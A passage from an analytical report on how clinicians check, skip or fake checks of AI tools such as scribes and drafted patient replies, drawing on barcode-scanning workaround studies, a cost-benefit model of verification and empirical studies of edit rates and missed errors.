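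*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review, cites a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice pushed accuracy significantly below the unaided baseline. It also notes that people defer more when an output is harder to verify independently, and that explanations from the AI don't reliably help.

Citations can make things worse. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 doctors in dermatology to answer 16 questions each. The doctors first answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and gave a final answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, because they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned only 23 right ones.

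The doctors were more likely to abandon a right answer when a citation seemed to support the AI's wrong one. In cases where the doctor had been right and the AI was wrong, the doctor held firm in 23 of 25 when no citation seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one did. These numbers are small, and the doctors rated the citations themselves, so a doctor who was already wavering may have rated them more generously. Still, glancing at a citation and finding that it looks relevant feels like checking, even though it doesn't show that the AI's answer is right.

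Some experiments find smaller effects. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' decisions, put automation bias in its purest form at about 7%. Time pressure didn't make this bias more frequent, though the sample may have been too small to show an increase. Participants under time pressure did move closer to the AI's wrong answers. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which the AI was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 assisted readings. Twelve readings met the strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error, which is 0.2% of the assisted readings and about a tenth of those in which the AI was wrong.

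Both ways of counting are fair. A hospital deciding whether to buy the tool cares about the 0.2%, but the tenth matters more for judging human oversight because it measures how often checking failed when there was an error to catch. In the mammogram study, checking failed far more often than that.

### When checking pays

People who check a tool less may be weighing whether more checking is worth the time and effort, which isn't necessarily a weakness on their part. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) argue that the term "over-reliance" can mislead because it suggests fixes, such as training, that may not work.

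The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. Let *p* be the share of drafts that contain an error, *d* the chance that a check catches an error, *H* the harm from an error that gets through, and *c* the cost of a check. Checking pays when

*p* × *d* × *H* > *c*

Suppose 5% of drafts are wrong, a check takes 2 minutes and catches 60% of errors, and each missed error takes 100 minutes to fix. A check then saves an average of 0.05 × 0.6 × 100 = 3 minutes, so it is worth doing. But other people may do most of the fixing. If the doctor who signs the note spends only 20 of the 100 minutes, a check saves that doctor an average of 0.6 minutes and takes 2. The doctor can therefore skip the check without any bias or misjudgment, even though skipping it leaves the hospital worse off.

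Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) model this conflict more fully in *Delegation and Verification Under AI*. Their worker chooses whether to hand a task to the AI and how much effort to put into verifying the result, while the employer has its own gains and losses from the outcome. They prove that a tiny difference in a worker's ability to verify can switch the best choice from one way of working to another, for example from checking the output to using it unchecked. A manager watching for a gradual decline might therefore miss the change.

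A better tool can also lead to worse results. Suppose the error rate in the example falls from 5% to 3%. A check now saves only 1.8 minutes, which is less than it takes, so even someone who bears all the harm from errors should stop checking. All 30 errors in 1,000 drafts then get through, up from 20 before the improvement.

This jump depends on checking being all or nothing. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) lets the worker choose how long to check, with each extra minute finding less than the one before. As the tool improves, a worker with accurate beliefs spends less time checking, and the share of finished drafts that still contain an error stays the same, until the tool is so good that checking would take more time than it saves. If an error takes an average of 5 minutes to find, 10 to repair and 600 to sort out if missed, that point comes at an error rate of about 0.85%. To be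 95% confident that a tool is that good, somebody would have to check 352 drafts and find no errors.

In this model, trusting the tool too much does harm that is easy to miss. A worker who thinks the tool makes a tenth of its actual errors can save about 12 minutes of working time per task, but loses 33.5 minutes overall once the harm from the extra missed errors is counted. Lijo tested the prediction on AI reviewers, which a deployer might use in place of busy staff. When the reviewer was told that a drafter's error rate was 3%, though it was really 30%, it checked nothing in 29 of 40 briefs, and wrong figures survived in 22.5% of the 40. When it was told the true rate, no wrong figures survived. Adding an instruction to treat the 3% as unverified made little difference.

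How carefully people check also depends on the effort involved. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions if correcting took extra effort. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), an interview study, users said they adjusted their oversight to the stakes, the time they had, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. Some chose to check low-priority work less closely, while others began checking less closely without noticing until later.

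### How checking less makes a tool look better

Users can't weigh these costs well without knowing the error rate, and they mostly learn it from the errors they catch. If they check a share *v* of *N* drafts, the number of errors that escape is

*N* × *p* × (1 − *v* × *d*)

and the errors they see, as a share of all drafts, are *p* × *v* × *d*. For 1,000 drafts with an error rate of 5% and checks that catch 60% of errors, the results are as follows.

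| Drafts checked | Errors caught | Errors that escape | Error rate the user sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 30 | 20 | 3% |
| Half | 15 | 35 | 1.5% |
| None | 0 | 50 | 0% |

Even to a user who checks every output, the tool looks better than it is, because the checks miss two errors in five. When the user starts checking only half of the outputs, the tool seems twice as good, although it has not changed.

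That impression can reinforce itself. Say a doctor has a busy month and checks only half the notes. Based on the errors found, the doctor now estimates that a check saves 0.015 × 100 = 1.5 minutes, which is less than the 2 minutes it takes. So the doctor stops checking and sees no more errors, even though a check would still save 3 minutes on average.

The spiral depends on the doctor counting unread notes as correct. Fifteen errors in the 500 notes checked is still 3%, so a doctor who counted only those notes would see no improvement. It seems unlikely that many people count this way, since a note they signed unread and never heard about again feels like a note that was fine. None of the experiments above measured this directly.

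Warnings about a tool's error rate probably lose their effect for a similar reason. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) models people who start from a stated error rate and lower their estimate after each correct answer or raise it after each error they notice. If their experience doesn't match the stated rate, it influences them less over time. The model assumes that people find out whether each answer was right. A doctor usually doesn't, and may count a wrong note as correct because nobody complained about it.

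Catching an error can prompt people who have been checking less to check more again. One person interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* said that finding an AI tool had cited a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it" and led to more checking. But this person had to notice the false citation first, and people who have stopped checking are the least likely to notice one.

Evidence about outcomes does not always correct a false impression. DHInsights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026) describes two experiments in which an AI sorted fictitious patients by how sensitive they were to a treatment. The sorting was wrong, and both groups responded equally well, yet the doctors judged the treatment more effective in the patients the AI had called highly sensitive. They made the same mistake when the treatment had no effect on anyone. The article gives no sample sizes, so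 it is hard to judge how reliable the result is.

### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that users pick the drafts to check at random, but they don't. A doctor who knows that the scribe often gets drug names wrong will read the medication list and skim the rest. If the half that gets checked contains 80% of the errors, 26 errors escape in 1,000 drafts instead of 35. But users need some idea of where the tool goes wrong to choose well, and a user who checks the drafts that look odd will miss mistakes in drafts that read smoothly.

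Errors also differ in the harm they do, but the formula counts a typing mistake and a tenfold overdose equally. A user could therefore catch most errors and still miss the ones that hurt patients. The formula also leaves out people who might notice an error later, such as a pharmacist who queries the dose.

The quality of the check can also vary, although the model fixes it at 60%. Suppose the doctor opens all 1,000 drafts but reads them half as well, catching 30% of errors. The doctor then catches 15 errors and misses 35, the same result as reading half the drafts properly and signing the rest unread, but could still truthfully say that they had opened every note.

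The most serious problem with the model is that it treats checking as a decision. This fits the people who told interviewers that they deliberately put less effort into minor tasks, but it doesn't fit the participants in the flight simulation very well. Under the model, people whose computer missed 7 of 16 faults had far more reason to watch the gauges than those whose computer missed 2, but they watched no better. They also had a joystick and fuel tanks to attend to, and a green light indicated that everything was OK.

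## Which workarounds would defeat the check, and which would falsify the record?

A doctor who has stopped reading an AI scribe's notes still has to get them into the patients' files. Suppose the software has a box to tick if the doctor has reviewed the note. Two doctors file notes they haven't read, and one leaves the box empty while the other ticks it. Both have skipped the check, but the second has also falsified the record, so a manager who goes through the records will find out only about the first.

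We can ask of any workaround whether anyone still examines the output and whether the record matches what happened. Koppel and colleagues sorted their fifteen types differently, by whether nurses left out a step, changed the order or did something unauthorised. That helps a designer find the step that causes trouble, but it doesn't show which workarounds a log would reveal, because all three groups include some that leave a normal-looking entry.

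The two questions give four combinations.

| | The record matches what happened | The record is wrong or missing |
|---|---|---|
| Someone examined the output | Honest override: a nurse can't scan a torn barcode, reads the label instead and logs the reason | Unrecorded check: a doctor decides on a drug and tells the nurse, but enters the order hours later |
| Nobody examined the output | Visible skip: a nurse gives a medicine without scanning it or reading the label, and the log shows no scan | Pro forma check: a second nurse signs for a medicine without looking at it |

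In *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a nurse on an English children's ward said that struggling with a barcode would delay care, "so I'll override it and manually sign it off". If the nurse then compares the label with the order by eye, this is an honest override. The patient keeps most of the scan's protection, and the hospital learns that the scan failed.

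Checks go unrecorded when staff have to work faster than the software allows. *The impact of electronic prescribing systems on healthcare professionals’ working practices* (Mohsin-Shaikh, Furniss and colleagues, 2019) describes nurses who start giving a drug on a doctor's spoken or handwritten order because the doctor is too busy to prescribe it electronically. Staff in a Dutch hospital department described the same habit in *Persisting workarounds in Electronic Health Record System use* (Boonstra, Jonker and colleagues, 2021), a study based on interviews with 17 staff and observation of six. The patient gets the drug the doctor intended, but if the doctor forgets to enter the order, the system shows no dose and a colleague could give another.

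The skips were visible in the burn unit where scanning compliance fell to 33%. Patients lost the protection of the skipped scans, but the low figures also led managers to step in.

The children's wards also had pro forma checks. Most medicines there needed two nurses to check them independently. In practice, one nurse would hold up the bottle and name the drug and the volume, and the other would say yes or no. The researchers called this "performative at best", but it produced both required signatures.

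### Why a pro forma check does the most damage

In a single case, a pro forma check is no worse than a visible skip, because an error gets through either way. But pro forma checks can let the problem last longer, because the record hides it. In the earlier example of 1,000 drafts, 20 errors escaped with full checking and 50 with none. Suppose a department handles that many drafts a month. If staff stop checking and the record shows it, a manager might step in after a month, when 30 extra errors have got through. If the record shows every draft as reviewed, it might take two years and an injured patient before anyone investigates, by which time 720 extra errors have got through.

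The false entry also changes what other people do. A pharmacist who sees a note marked as reviewed by a doctor has less reason to query an odd dose in it. A tool also looks better when people check it less, so the deployer might extend it to riskier work.

This ranking has exceptions. An unrecorded check can sometimes do more harm, for instance if a patient gets a second dose of a strong painkiller. A visible skip is better than a hidden one only if somebody reads the log. And if a check rarely caught anything, faking it does patients little harm. One nurse on the children's wards said of a dose that hadn't changed in three shifts, "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today", and saw no reason to repeat the whole process.

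### Nine predictions for AI tools

The barcode workarounds suggest how people will get round the checks on AI tools. In the table below, a direct precedent means researchers have documented clinical staff doing essentially the same thing with an older system. A partial precedent is a similar practice that left more of the control in place, or one that supports only part of the prediction. These labels don't indicate how common each workaround will be.

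| Workaround | Failure that provokes it | Control it defeats | Trace it leaves | Clinical precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signing before reading | Drafts take long to read and are usually right | Verification step, attestation | A normal signature, soon after the draft appears | Direct: charting a dose before the patient takes it |
| Approving in batches | Drafts pile up after an outage or a slow spell | Verification step | Many approvals close together | Partial: scanning a row of barcodes from a sleeve |
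| One colleague approving for another | The second reader is busy, and errors are rare | Second reader | Both of the required names | Direct: a second nurse confirming without looking |
| Choosing the first reason in a menu | Too many false alarms | Override reasons | One reason far more common than the rest | Partial: careless reasons for overriding drug alerts |
| Relabelling a case so that the tool accepts it | The tool refuses or garbles some types of case | Rules that depend on the type of case | A valid but false label | Direct: entering the nearest available diagnosis |
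| Pasting output into a system that doesn't store the draft | The tool doesn't connect to the main record, or saving fails | Audit trail | Finished text with no draft behind it | Partial: copied notes |
| Sharing a login | Logging in is slow, or a colleague has no access | Attestation, audit trail | The wrong person's name | Direct: shared logins for patient records |
| Moving to an unapproved tool | The approved tool is down, slow or inaccurate | All of the deployer's controls | Perhaps a fall in use of the approved tool | Partial: private Word and Excel files |
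| Redrafting until a warning disappears | Warnings that look like false alarms | The warning | A clean final draft | None |

It isn't surprising that eight of the nine have some precedent, since most of them started from the barcode list.

Signing before reviewing, approving in batches and approving for a colleague all tend to produce checks in name only. Someone who relabels a case or borrows a login may read the output carefully, but still puts false information in the record. Pasting text and using unapproved tools leave a gap in the record, whether or not anyone reads the text.

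### Approving without reading

Nurses who chart a medicine before giving it usually make the entry true within minutes, because the patient is still waiting for the tablet. A doctor who signs a note intending to read it later has no such reminder, because the signed note drops off the to-do list and the next patient comes in.

Evidence on drug alerts suggests that people who promise to check something later often don't. Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, studied warnings about drug interactions at primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. To override a serious warning, the prescriber had to choose a reason, and the first on the list was "will monitor as recommended". The researchers reviewed eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates. In 121 cases, the drug combination was acceptable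 and the prescriber had promised to monitor the patient. According to the charts, the monitoring took place in only 43 of these cases (35.5%).

Statements about the past held up better. In 63 of the 78 cases (81%) where prescribers chose "patient has already tolerated combination", the patient had been on the newer drug long enough for this to be plausible. These prescribers weren't typical, and the reviewers looked for a test ordered within a set period, so they may have missed doctors who asked about symptoms instead. Still, a signature from someone who plans to read a document later probably deserves less trust than one from someone who says they have read it, and a log doesn't distinguish between them.

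The barcode case is a weaker precedent for batch approval. When nurses scanned barcodes from a sleeve, the computer still compared every code with the orders. Suppose an AI scribe has been stalling all week, and a doctor selects the forty notes that have piled up and clicks "approve all" without reading them. The doctor has skipped the only planned comparison between each note and the consultation.

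The evidence is strongest for approving on a colleague's behalf. *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and Raban, 2021) reports on direct observation of 298 nurses on children's wards. According to the review *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, the nurses carried out more than 90% of the double checks, but only about 1% were fully independent. In most checks, something the first nurse said or did influenced the second. These "primed" checks did not significantly reduce errors.

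Staff can also sign for a check after completing only a small part of it. In the simulation *Opioid Room of Horrors*, hospital staff completed a median of one of the seven items in a double check. Just under half checked the dose, and fewer than 30% completed each of the other items. Someone reading the record afterwards would see that a double check had taken place, but not how few items it covered.

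An AI draft may prime a second reader even more strongly than a nurse holding up a bottle primes a colleague, since the text is complete and has a colleague's name on it. To check independently, the second reader would have to start with the recording or the case file and read the draft afterwards, which takes much longer than approving or rejecting the draft.

### Giving the software an answer it will accept

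A nurse told Boonstra and colleagues that allergy pop-ups came so often that "I hardly notice them anymore". When the nurse wanted to look something up while talking to a patient, they would have to close a question first.

Some systems require users to give a reason before continuing, but those reasons can be worthless. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) covers 31 months of drug alerts at two hospitals in Riyadh. Doctors overrode 4.2 million of them, or 95.2%. For 43% of the overrides, the reason was "Physician Approved Override", which is true of any override by a doctor. Doctors gave no reason for another 38%. They typed an explanation in only 13,461 cases, and 68% of these were meaningless strings such as "CCCC".

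Almost 80% of the alerts were about duplicate drugs, and many must have seemed pointless. A doctor who combined warfarin tablets of different strengths to make a 9 mg dose could set off several. On the inpatient wards, the system produced more than three alerts for every medicine ordered.

An override could be sound even when its logged reason was meaningless. Two pharmacists reviewed a sample of 307 overrides and judged 244 (79%) appropriate, though for drug-allergy alerts they agreed with only 39 of 74. The sample gave rare types of alert far more weight than they had in practice, so 79% isn't an estimate for all 4.2 million. Nobody could use the logged reasons to separate the sound overrides from the dangerous ones, so the pharmacists had to open each patient's record.

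It is less certain that people choose a reason because it comes first, so the table marks that precedent as partial. In the study by Slight and colleagues, "will monitor as recommended" was both the first reason on the list and the most common choice, at 43.9%. But it is also a believable reason for overriding an alert about an interaction between two drugs. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, lists it among the most common reasons for overriding such alerts, so its popularity may have little to do with its position. A deployer could test whether position matters by shuffling the order of the reasons.

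Staff sometimes enter false information because the system won't accept the correct information. Blijleven and colleagues saw clinicians type "x" in mandatory fields when they didn't know the answer, and pick the closest diagnosis when the right one wasn't listed. Doctors in other departments discovered they could add free text to their patient lists through a field built for newborn intensive care. This annoyed the newborn unit's staff, who thought it polluted their records.

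Dutch staff in the study by Boonstra and colleagues described similar workarounds. A nurse who emptied a catheter bag at 11 p.m. would enter 9.59 p.m., because the system closed the day at 10. A doctor described a pop-up that blocked prescribing until the user entered new data, even though the doctor had answered the same question four weeks earlier. In that situation, the doctor said, "you are just going to make it up".

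Something similar could happen with an AI scribe that handles follow-up visits well but garbles first appointments. A doctor who labels a first appointment as a follow-up may get a better draft, and if the doctor then reads it carefully, the patient comes to no harm. But if the hospital requires extra review of notes on new patients, the mislabelled note will miss that review. The deployer will also see few complaints about first appointments, because doctors have been labelling the difficult ones as follow-ups, and may conclude that the fault has gone.

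### Text with no history and entries with the wrong name

An AI tool can only keep a history of the work people do inside it. If the tool doesn't connect to the hospital's main record, the doctor copies the draft across, and the patient's file contains the finished text with no sign of what the tool wrote and what the doctor changed.

Clinicians already copy much of the text in their notes. Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia examined 104 million clinical notes for *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (2022) and found that 50.1% of the words were duplicated from earlier notes. About half of the duplicated text came from notes by other people. The researchers suggest that clinicians copy text to cope with the way record systems work.

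*The Growing Use of Copy-Paste* (Grattan, Florig and colleagues, 2026) examined how accurate copied text is. In an American intensive care unit, the copied share of trainee doctors' notes rose from 42% in 2017 to 56% in 2022, while the share they typed or dictated fell from 18% to 9%. A reviewer compared the copied passages in 173 notes with test results, orders and medication records, and found 521 errors, with at least one in 86% of the notes. Of these errors, 86 were in the safety checklist, the part of the note meant to catch oversights. In 18 notes, the whole physical examination came from another author, so the doctor who wrote the note may not have done the examination it describes.

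The study didn't check the typed passages, so it can't show that copying produces more errors than typing. Notes with more copied text didn't have more errors overall, though they did have slightly more outdated statements. The study is only a partial precedent for pasted AI output, because these doctors mostly copied text within one record system, which tracked where the text came from.

When people share a login, the record is complete but has the wrong name on it. Five support staff told Boonstra and colleagues that this happened in their hospital, though most of the people interviewed denied doing it. One doctor could imagine a nurse phoning to ask whether a patient may have a drug, and the doctor, busy elsewhere, telling the nurse to just fix it. In *The role of undergraduate medical students training in respect for patient confidentiality*, a survey of medical students, 145 (59.2%)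 said they had opened patients' records with access that a health professional had given them. The question was about opening records, so the answers don't show how often staff approve things in each other's names. But if five people on a team share one licence for an AI tool, the "reviewed by" field could show the same name every time.

Staff also move their work out of the official system. A doctor in the Dutch hospital kept a separate Word file on patients, because reading the day's notes meant opening and closing them one at a time. The staff who planned admissions used a spreadsheet because the record system had no planning function. These are partial precedents for shadow AI, because they show that people will leave a system that doesn't do what they need. But unlike a Word file, which contains only what somebody put there, a chatbot on a private phone can add a symptom that the patient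 never mentioned. The doctor may catch the error, but the deployer has no draft to compare with the finished note, and may not know that the doctor used a chatbot.

### Where the comparison could fail

Audit trails for AI tools may be more useful than the comparison with barcodes suggests. A barcode log holds little more than codes, times, names and reasons. The record system in the study by Grattan and colleagues sorts every character of a note into one of 12 categories by source, which let the researchers measure copying in 60,127 notes. An AI tool could also store the original draft, every change to it and how long it was open. If a doctor approved forty notes in a minute, those records would provide a kind of evidence that barcode logs lacked when nurses used taped barcodes.

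Even a full edit history has limits. The source labels on the intensive care notes showed which passages were copies, but a person with access to the patients' data still had to find out which were wrong. The history also misses text that people paste elsewhere or write with a different tool.

In other ways the comparison may be too optimistic. A nurse who scans a copied wristband still gets an automatic check of the drug, dose and time against the order, and loses only the confirmation of who is in the bed. Many AI drafts have no second source they can be automatically checked against, so a doctor who approves one unread may remove the whole check.

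Generative tools also allow some workarounds that scanners didn't. A nurse who scans the wrong packet twice gets the same alert twice. But if a doctor asks an AI scribe for a new draft because one passage carries a warning, the passage may come back reworded, with the same factual error but no warning. Unless the system stores earlier drafts, later reviewers won't know there was a warning.

AI tools can also write the false entries. Even if a deployer requires a justification in the user's own words, a busy doctor can now ask a chatbot for a paragraph that names the right drug and the right risk. An analyst could have filtered "CCCC" out of the Riyadh logs in minutes, but would have to open the patient's chart to check whether a fluent justification is true.

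## What do clinicians and social workers do with AI tools in practice?

Researchers found most of the barcode workarounds by watching nurses and talking to them. To study AI tools, they have mostly compared what the tool drafted with what the user signed, or planted errors in drafts and counted how many users missed. These methods can show that a check was weak, but they aren't good at identifying workarounds, because a workaround is deliberate and the text shows little about what the user intended.

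Suppose an AI scribe writes that a patient should keep taking a drug the doctor has just stopped, and the error ends up in the signed note. The doctor might have read the whole note and missed the error, or signed without opening the note because the waiting room was full. Only the second is a workaround, but the record looks the same in both cases. Telling doctors to follow the procedure might get them to read notes before signing, but it wouldn't help a doctor who had read the note and still missed the error.

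### What doctors change in an AI scribe's notes

In July and August 2024, 31 doctors at the University of California, Davis volunteered to try an AI scribe, which drafted 7,545 notes for them. The doctors rated 356 of the drafts, usually on the day of the visit (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026, *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*). They found that 18% of these drafts left out something they would have included, 11.5% contained something made up, and 9.3% misused something said during the visit. One draft listed a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's.

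Most of the errors were mild or moderate, but 19 drafts (5.3%) contained an error that the doctor rated as a serious or imminent risk if left uncorrected, such as a wrong dose in the treatment plan or a false statement that the patient had diabetes. The true rate could be higher, since doctors could report only the errors they noticed. The doctors had volunteered, yet they rated fewer drafts than the project had asked for, even though the form took a median of 38 seconds to fill in.

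According to figures from the company that made the scribe, doctors changed 9% of the words in the typical note and left 143 of 960 notes unedited (a "zero-edit rate" of 14.9%). Individual doctors' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% of words changed. Because of technical problems, the company could supply figures for single notes in only about one case in eight, so even automatic records can be mostly missing.

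Taylor and colleagues reported errors and edits separately, so we can't tell how many of the seriously wrong drafts went unedited. If editing were unrelated to errors, about 0.8% of notes (0.053 × 0.149), or some 60 of the 7,545, would be both seriously wrong and unedited. The real share could be anywhere from zero, if doctors edited every seriously wrong draft, to 5.3%, if they edited none. Even the real share wouldn't include every seriously wrong note that reached a patient's file, because a doctor can reword one paragraph and leave a wrong dose in the next.

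Doctors may leave a note unedited because they read it and found nothing to correct. In the pilot, doctors had no concerns about 68% of the drafts they rated, yet they left only 14.9% of notes unedited, so they must have changed many notes that had nothing wrong with them.

The clearest example is the ear, nose and throat specialists, who reported no problems in any of the 26 drafts they rated, even though doctors in their specialty changed 34.4% of the words in the typical note. In family practice, where doctors did find errors, the figure was 8.3%. The 34.4% figure comes from only 21 notes, so it may be unreliable, but it suggests that a lot of editing has more to do with a specialty's preferred style than with mistakes.

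Guo and colleagues asked 30 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine why they edited AI drafts. Some edits corrected misheard words, remarks attributed to the wrong speaker, or statements that were too confident. Others were meant to reduce the clinicians' legal risk or meet billing rules. A clinician could therefore have edited a note heavily for billing and hardly checked its medication list.

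Some clinicians may change almost nothing. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (Cho, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared AI drafts with final versions for 71,173 sections of notes, also at Irvine. It sorted 207 clinicians into three groups by how they edited. Four clinicians left every section unchanged, while the 175 moderate editors left an average of 5.5% of sections unchanged and the 28 heavy editors left 1.7%.

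Those four may still have read and corrected their notes, because the study counted only words and phrases from a dictionary of everyday and clinical medical terms. A clinician who corrected 50 mg to 5 mg and changed nothing else would have counted as making no change. Clinicians also needed only 11 sections to qualify, so the four may have written few notes. Their pattern is what you would expect from someone who signs notes unread, which is a good reason to ask them about it, but it doesn't establish a workaround.

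Surveys also have limits as evidence of how closely clinicians check AI output. *Ambient AI in primary care* surveyed British general practitioners, including 141 who used AI scribes. Of these users, 44% said they found errors in 10 to 30% of the documentation. While 41% said they corrected nearly all of the documentation, 16% said they corrected 10% or less. Some of the 16% may check very little, and some may have a scribe that makes few mistakes. About half of the users considered the errors insignificant or minor, which would be a reason to read less closely if they were right.

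### Why accepting most of the text can be reasonable

The largest of these studies, *AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare* (Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin, 2026), followed 1,868 doctors in an American hospital network as they gained access to an AI scribe made by Abridge. Doctors accepted 80 to 90% of the AI's text without changing it, which could suggest that they approved drafts with little checking.

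However, that figure covers only the notes that doctors kept, which were 24 to 29% of those the scribe produced. If doctors threw out the bad drafts, the remaining ones shouldn't have needed much editing. Discarding a draft is also a fairly strict form of checking. Doctors could also copy single sections of a draft into the patient's file by hand, so the acceptance figure may leave out some notes that they used in part.

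Aslim and colleagues also estimate that acceptance rises by 10.8 percentage points after six to twelve months of experience, but this may be too high. For primary care doctors, they estimate a rise of 30.5 points from a starting rate of 80 to 85%, which would put acceptance above 100%. The monthly averages, which are probably a better guide, stay roughly level. Aslim and colleagues suggest that doctors learn to work with the scribe as a partner, but acceptance would also rise if doctors gradually stopped reading its output.

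Once doctors in the study had access to the scribe, they spent less time writing notes and saw five or six more patients a month. Their output, in the units that American hospitals use to measure doctors' work, rose by about 20%. Bonuses typically depend on those units, so a doctor who uses a spare ten minutes for another appointment may earn more than one who uses it to reread notes.

Abridge's software makes checking easier because a doctor can highlight any part of the draft note and see the passage of the conversation it came from, instead of relying on memory. But this network keeps the recording and transcript for only 30 days. If a patient complains three months later that the note is wrong, an investigator can no longer check it against either one.

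### What doctors miss in replies to patients

Many American hospitals let patients write to their doctors through an online portal, and some now use AI to draft the replies. In a 2025 simulation experiment by Biro and colleagues, described in Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, 20 primary care doctors reviewed and edited 18 AI drafts. Four of the drafts contained serious errors. One misspelled the name of a medicine, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, one missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and one treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

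PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports how 20 doctors handled AI-drafted messages containing four errors. At least 13 doctors missed each error, and only one doctor corrected all four. On average, doctors missed two thirds of the errors. Depending on the draft, 35% to 45% of doctors sent the faulty message unchanged. Afterwards, 90% said they found the drafts trustworthy and 75% thought they were safe to use.

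These figures also show that doctors can edit a draft without correcting its error. At least 65% of the doctors missed each error, but no more than 45% sent the draft unedited. For every faulty draft, therefore, at least a fifth of the doctors changed something and still sent the error to the patient, and a record of their edits would have made them look careful.

This is strong evidence of weak checking, but not of a workaround. The doctors had agreed to take part in a study where their only task was to review drafts, so most of them had probably read what they sent. Biro and colleagues point to complacency, since 14 of the 18 drafts were sound. The figures also don't show how many of the doctors would have recognised the blood clot if they had written the reply from scratch.

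A smaller study of emergency doctors suggests that the type of error matters. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports one fabrication and six omissions in 50 AI drafts. The fabricated passage described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors who worked from that draft deleted the passage, and the least experienced of the six left it in. This is a much better result than in the simulation by Biro and colleagues, but it concerns a single error.

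Omissions are harder to catch by reading. A doctor can check a sentence about a splint against what happened, but a missing warning leaves nothing to check. To notice the gap, the doctor has to think the case through again, which is much of the work the draft was supposed to save. The same may be true of the child with ketoacidosis. The advice about stomach bugs could have been sensible for another child, so a doctor who only asked whether each sentence was reasonable might have found nothing to correct.

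Not every omission is a failure of oversight, though. When the emergency doctors wrote notes by hand on cases where the AI had left something out, they left out the same item in 21 of 36 notes. They may not have thought it worth recording.

Omissions also seem to get through in real use, though the evidence is thin. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,570 drafts from Stanford's hospital system, of which clinicians had used 132 (8.4%). The drafts they used contained an average of 0.27 errors each, compared with 0.69 in those they discarded, so clinicians were reasonably good at picking the better ones. They were especially good at avoiding drafts with obvious faults, such as the wrong patient's name in the greeting. But a few subtler faults were slightly more common in the drafts they used, including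 failures to say that the patient needed more urgent care.

The difference for urgent care was 1.1 percentage points, which is one or two messages out of 132 drafts. An AI system labelled the errors, and its labels exactly matched a doctor's on only half of the 100 messages the doctor reviewed. The overall gap between used and discarded drafts is large enough to take seriously. The finding about subtle errors is more tentative, though it fits the simulation results.

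Ignoring more than 90% of the drafts isn't a workaround either, because clinicians are free to write their own replies and do so openly. This is one of the safest ways to respond to a tool that is often wrong, because patients get a reply that somebody thought about and the hospital can see the low usage in its figures.

### The work of fixing a draft

A draft that needs a lot of work gives the user a reason to look for a shortcut. In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate how much work AI drafts would create. They had AI models reply to patients' messages and compared each reply with one a clinician had written to the same message.

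Seegmiller and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best among the commercial models they tried. Its drafts covered 43% of what the clinician wrote, but the clinician would have kept only 20% of the draft because it contained so much else. Combining the two figures into a single score, they estimate that the best drafts would reduce editing by about a quarter compared with writing from scratch. Newer models may well do better.

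Much of the remaining editing has nothing to do with errors. When researchers used one clinician's reply as a draft for another, it reduced editing by only 24%. Clinicians disagree with each other about what to tell a patient almost as much as they disagree with the AI. This is another reason to interpret edit rates carefully, since a doctor who rewrites three quarters of a draft may have found it dangerous or may just prefer different wording.

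The drafts did have one fault that matters for safety. Clinicians asked the patient about symptoms in 36% of their replies, but models without special instructions or training did so in only 2%. Dartmouth's account of the study, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), gives the example of a 32-year-old woman who took a drug for acid reflux and was worried about constant nausea. The AI's draft suggested the medication might require changes to her diet, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant. A busy clinician could approve the AI's draft without noticing that it left out the most useful question.

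Sarah Preum, one of the researchers, warns in the same account that doctors could end up "playing AI janitor and fixing mistakes". The study can't show how often that happens, because nobody edited the drafts for real patients and the researchers haven't yet measured editing time. Co-author Timothy Burdick, a family doctor, says colleagues save about 25% of their time on short messages. He guesses that a draft helps substantially only if the doctor has to change less than 30% of it.

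Hospitals that use AI to draft replies to patient messages have measured modest time savings. Researchers at New York University found that the drafts cut response times by about 20 seconds, or 7%, and TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* adds that reviewing and editing them might cancel out the gain. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that in real-world pilots, clinicians seldom used the drafts, nearly always needed to edit the ones they did use, and didn't consistently save time, though many felt less burdened.

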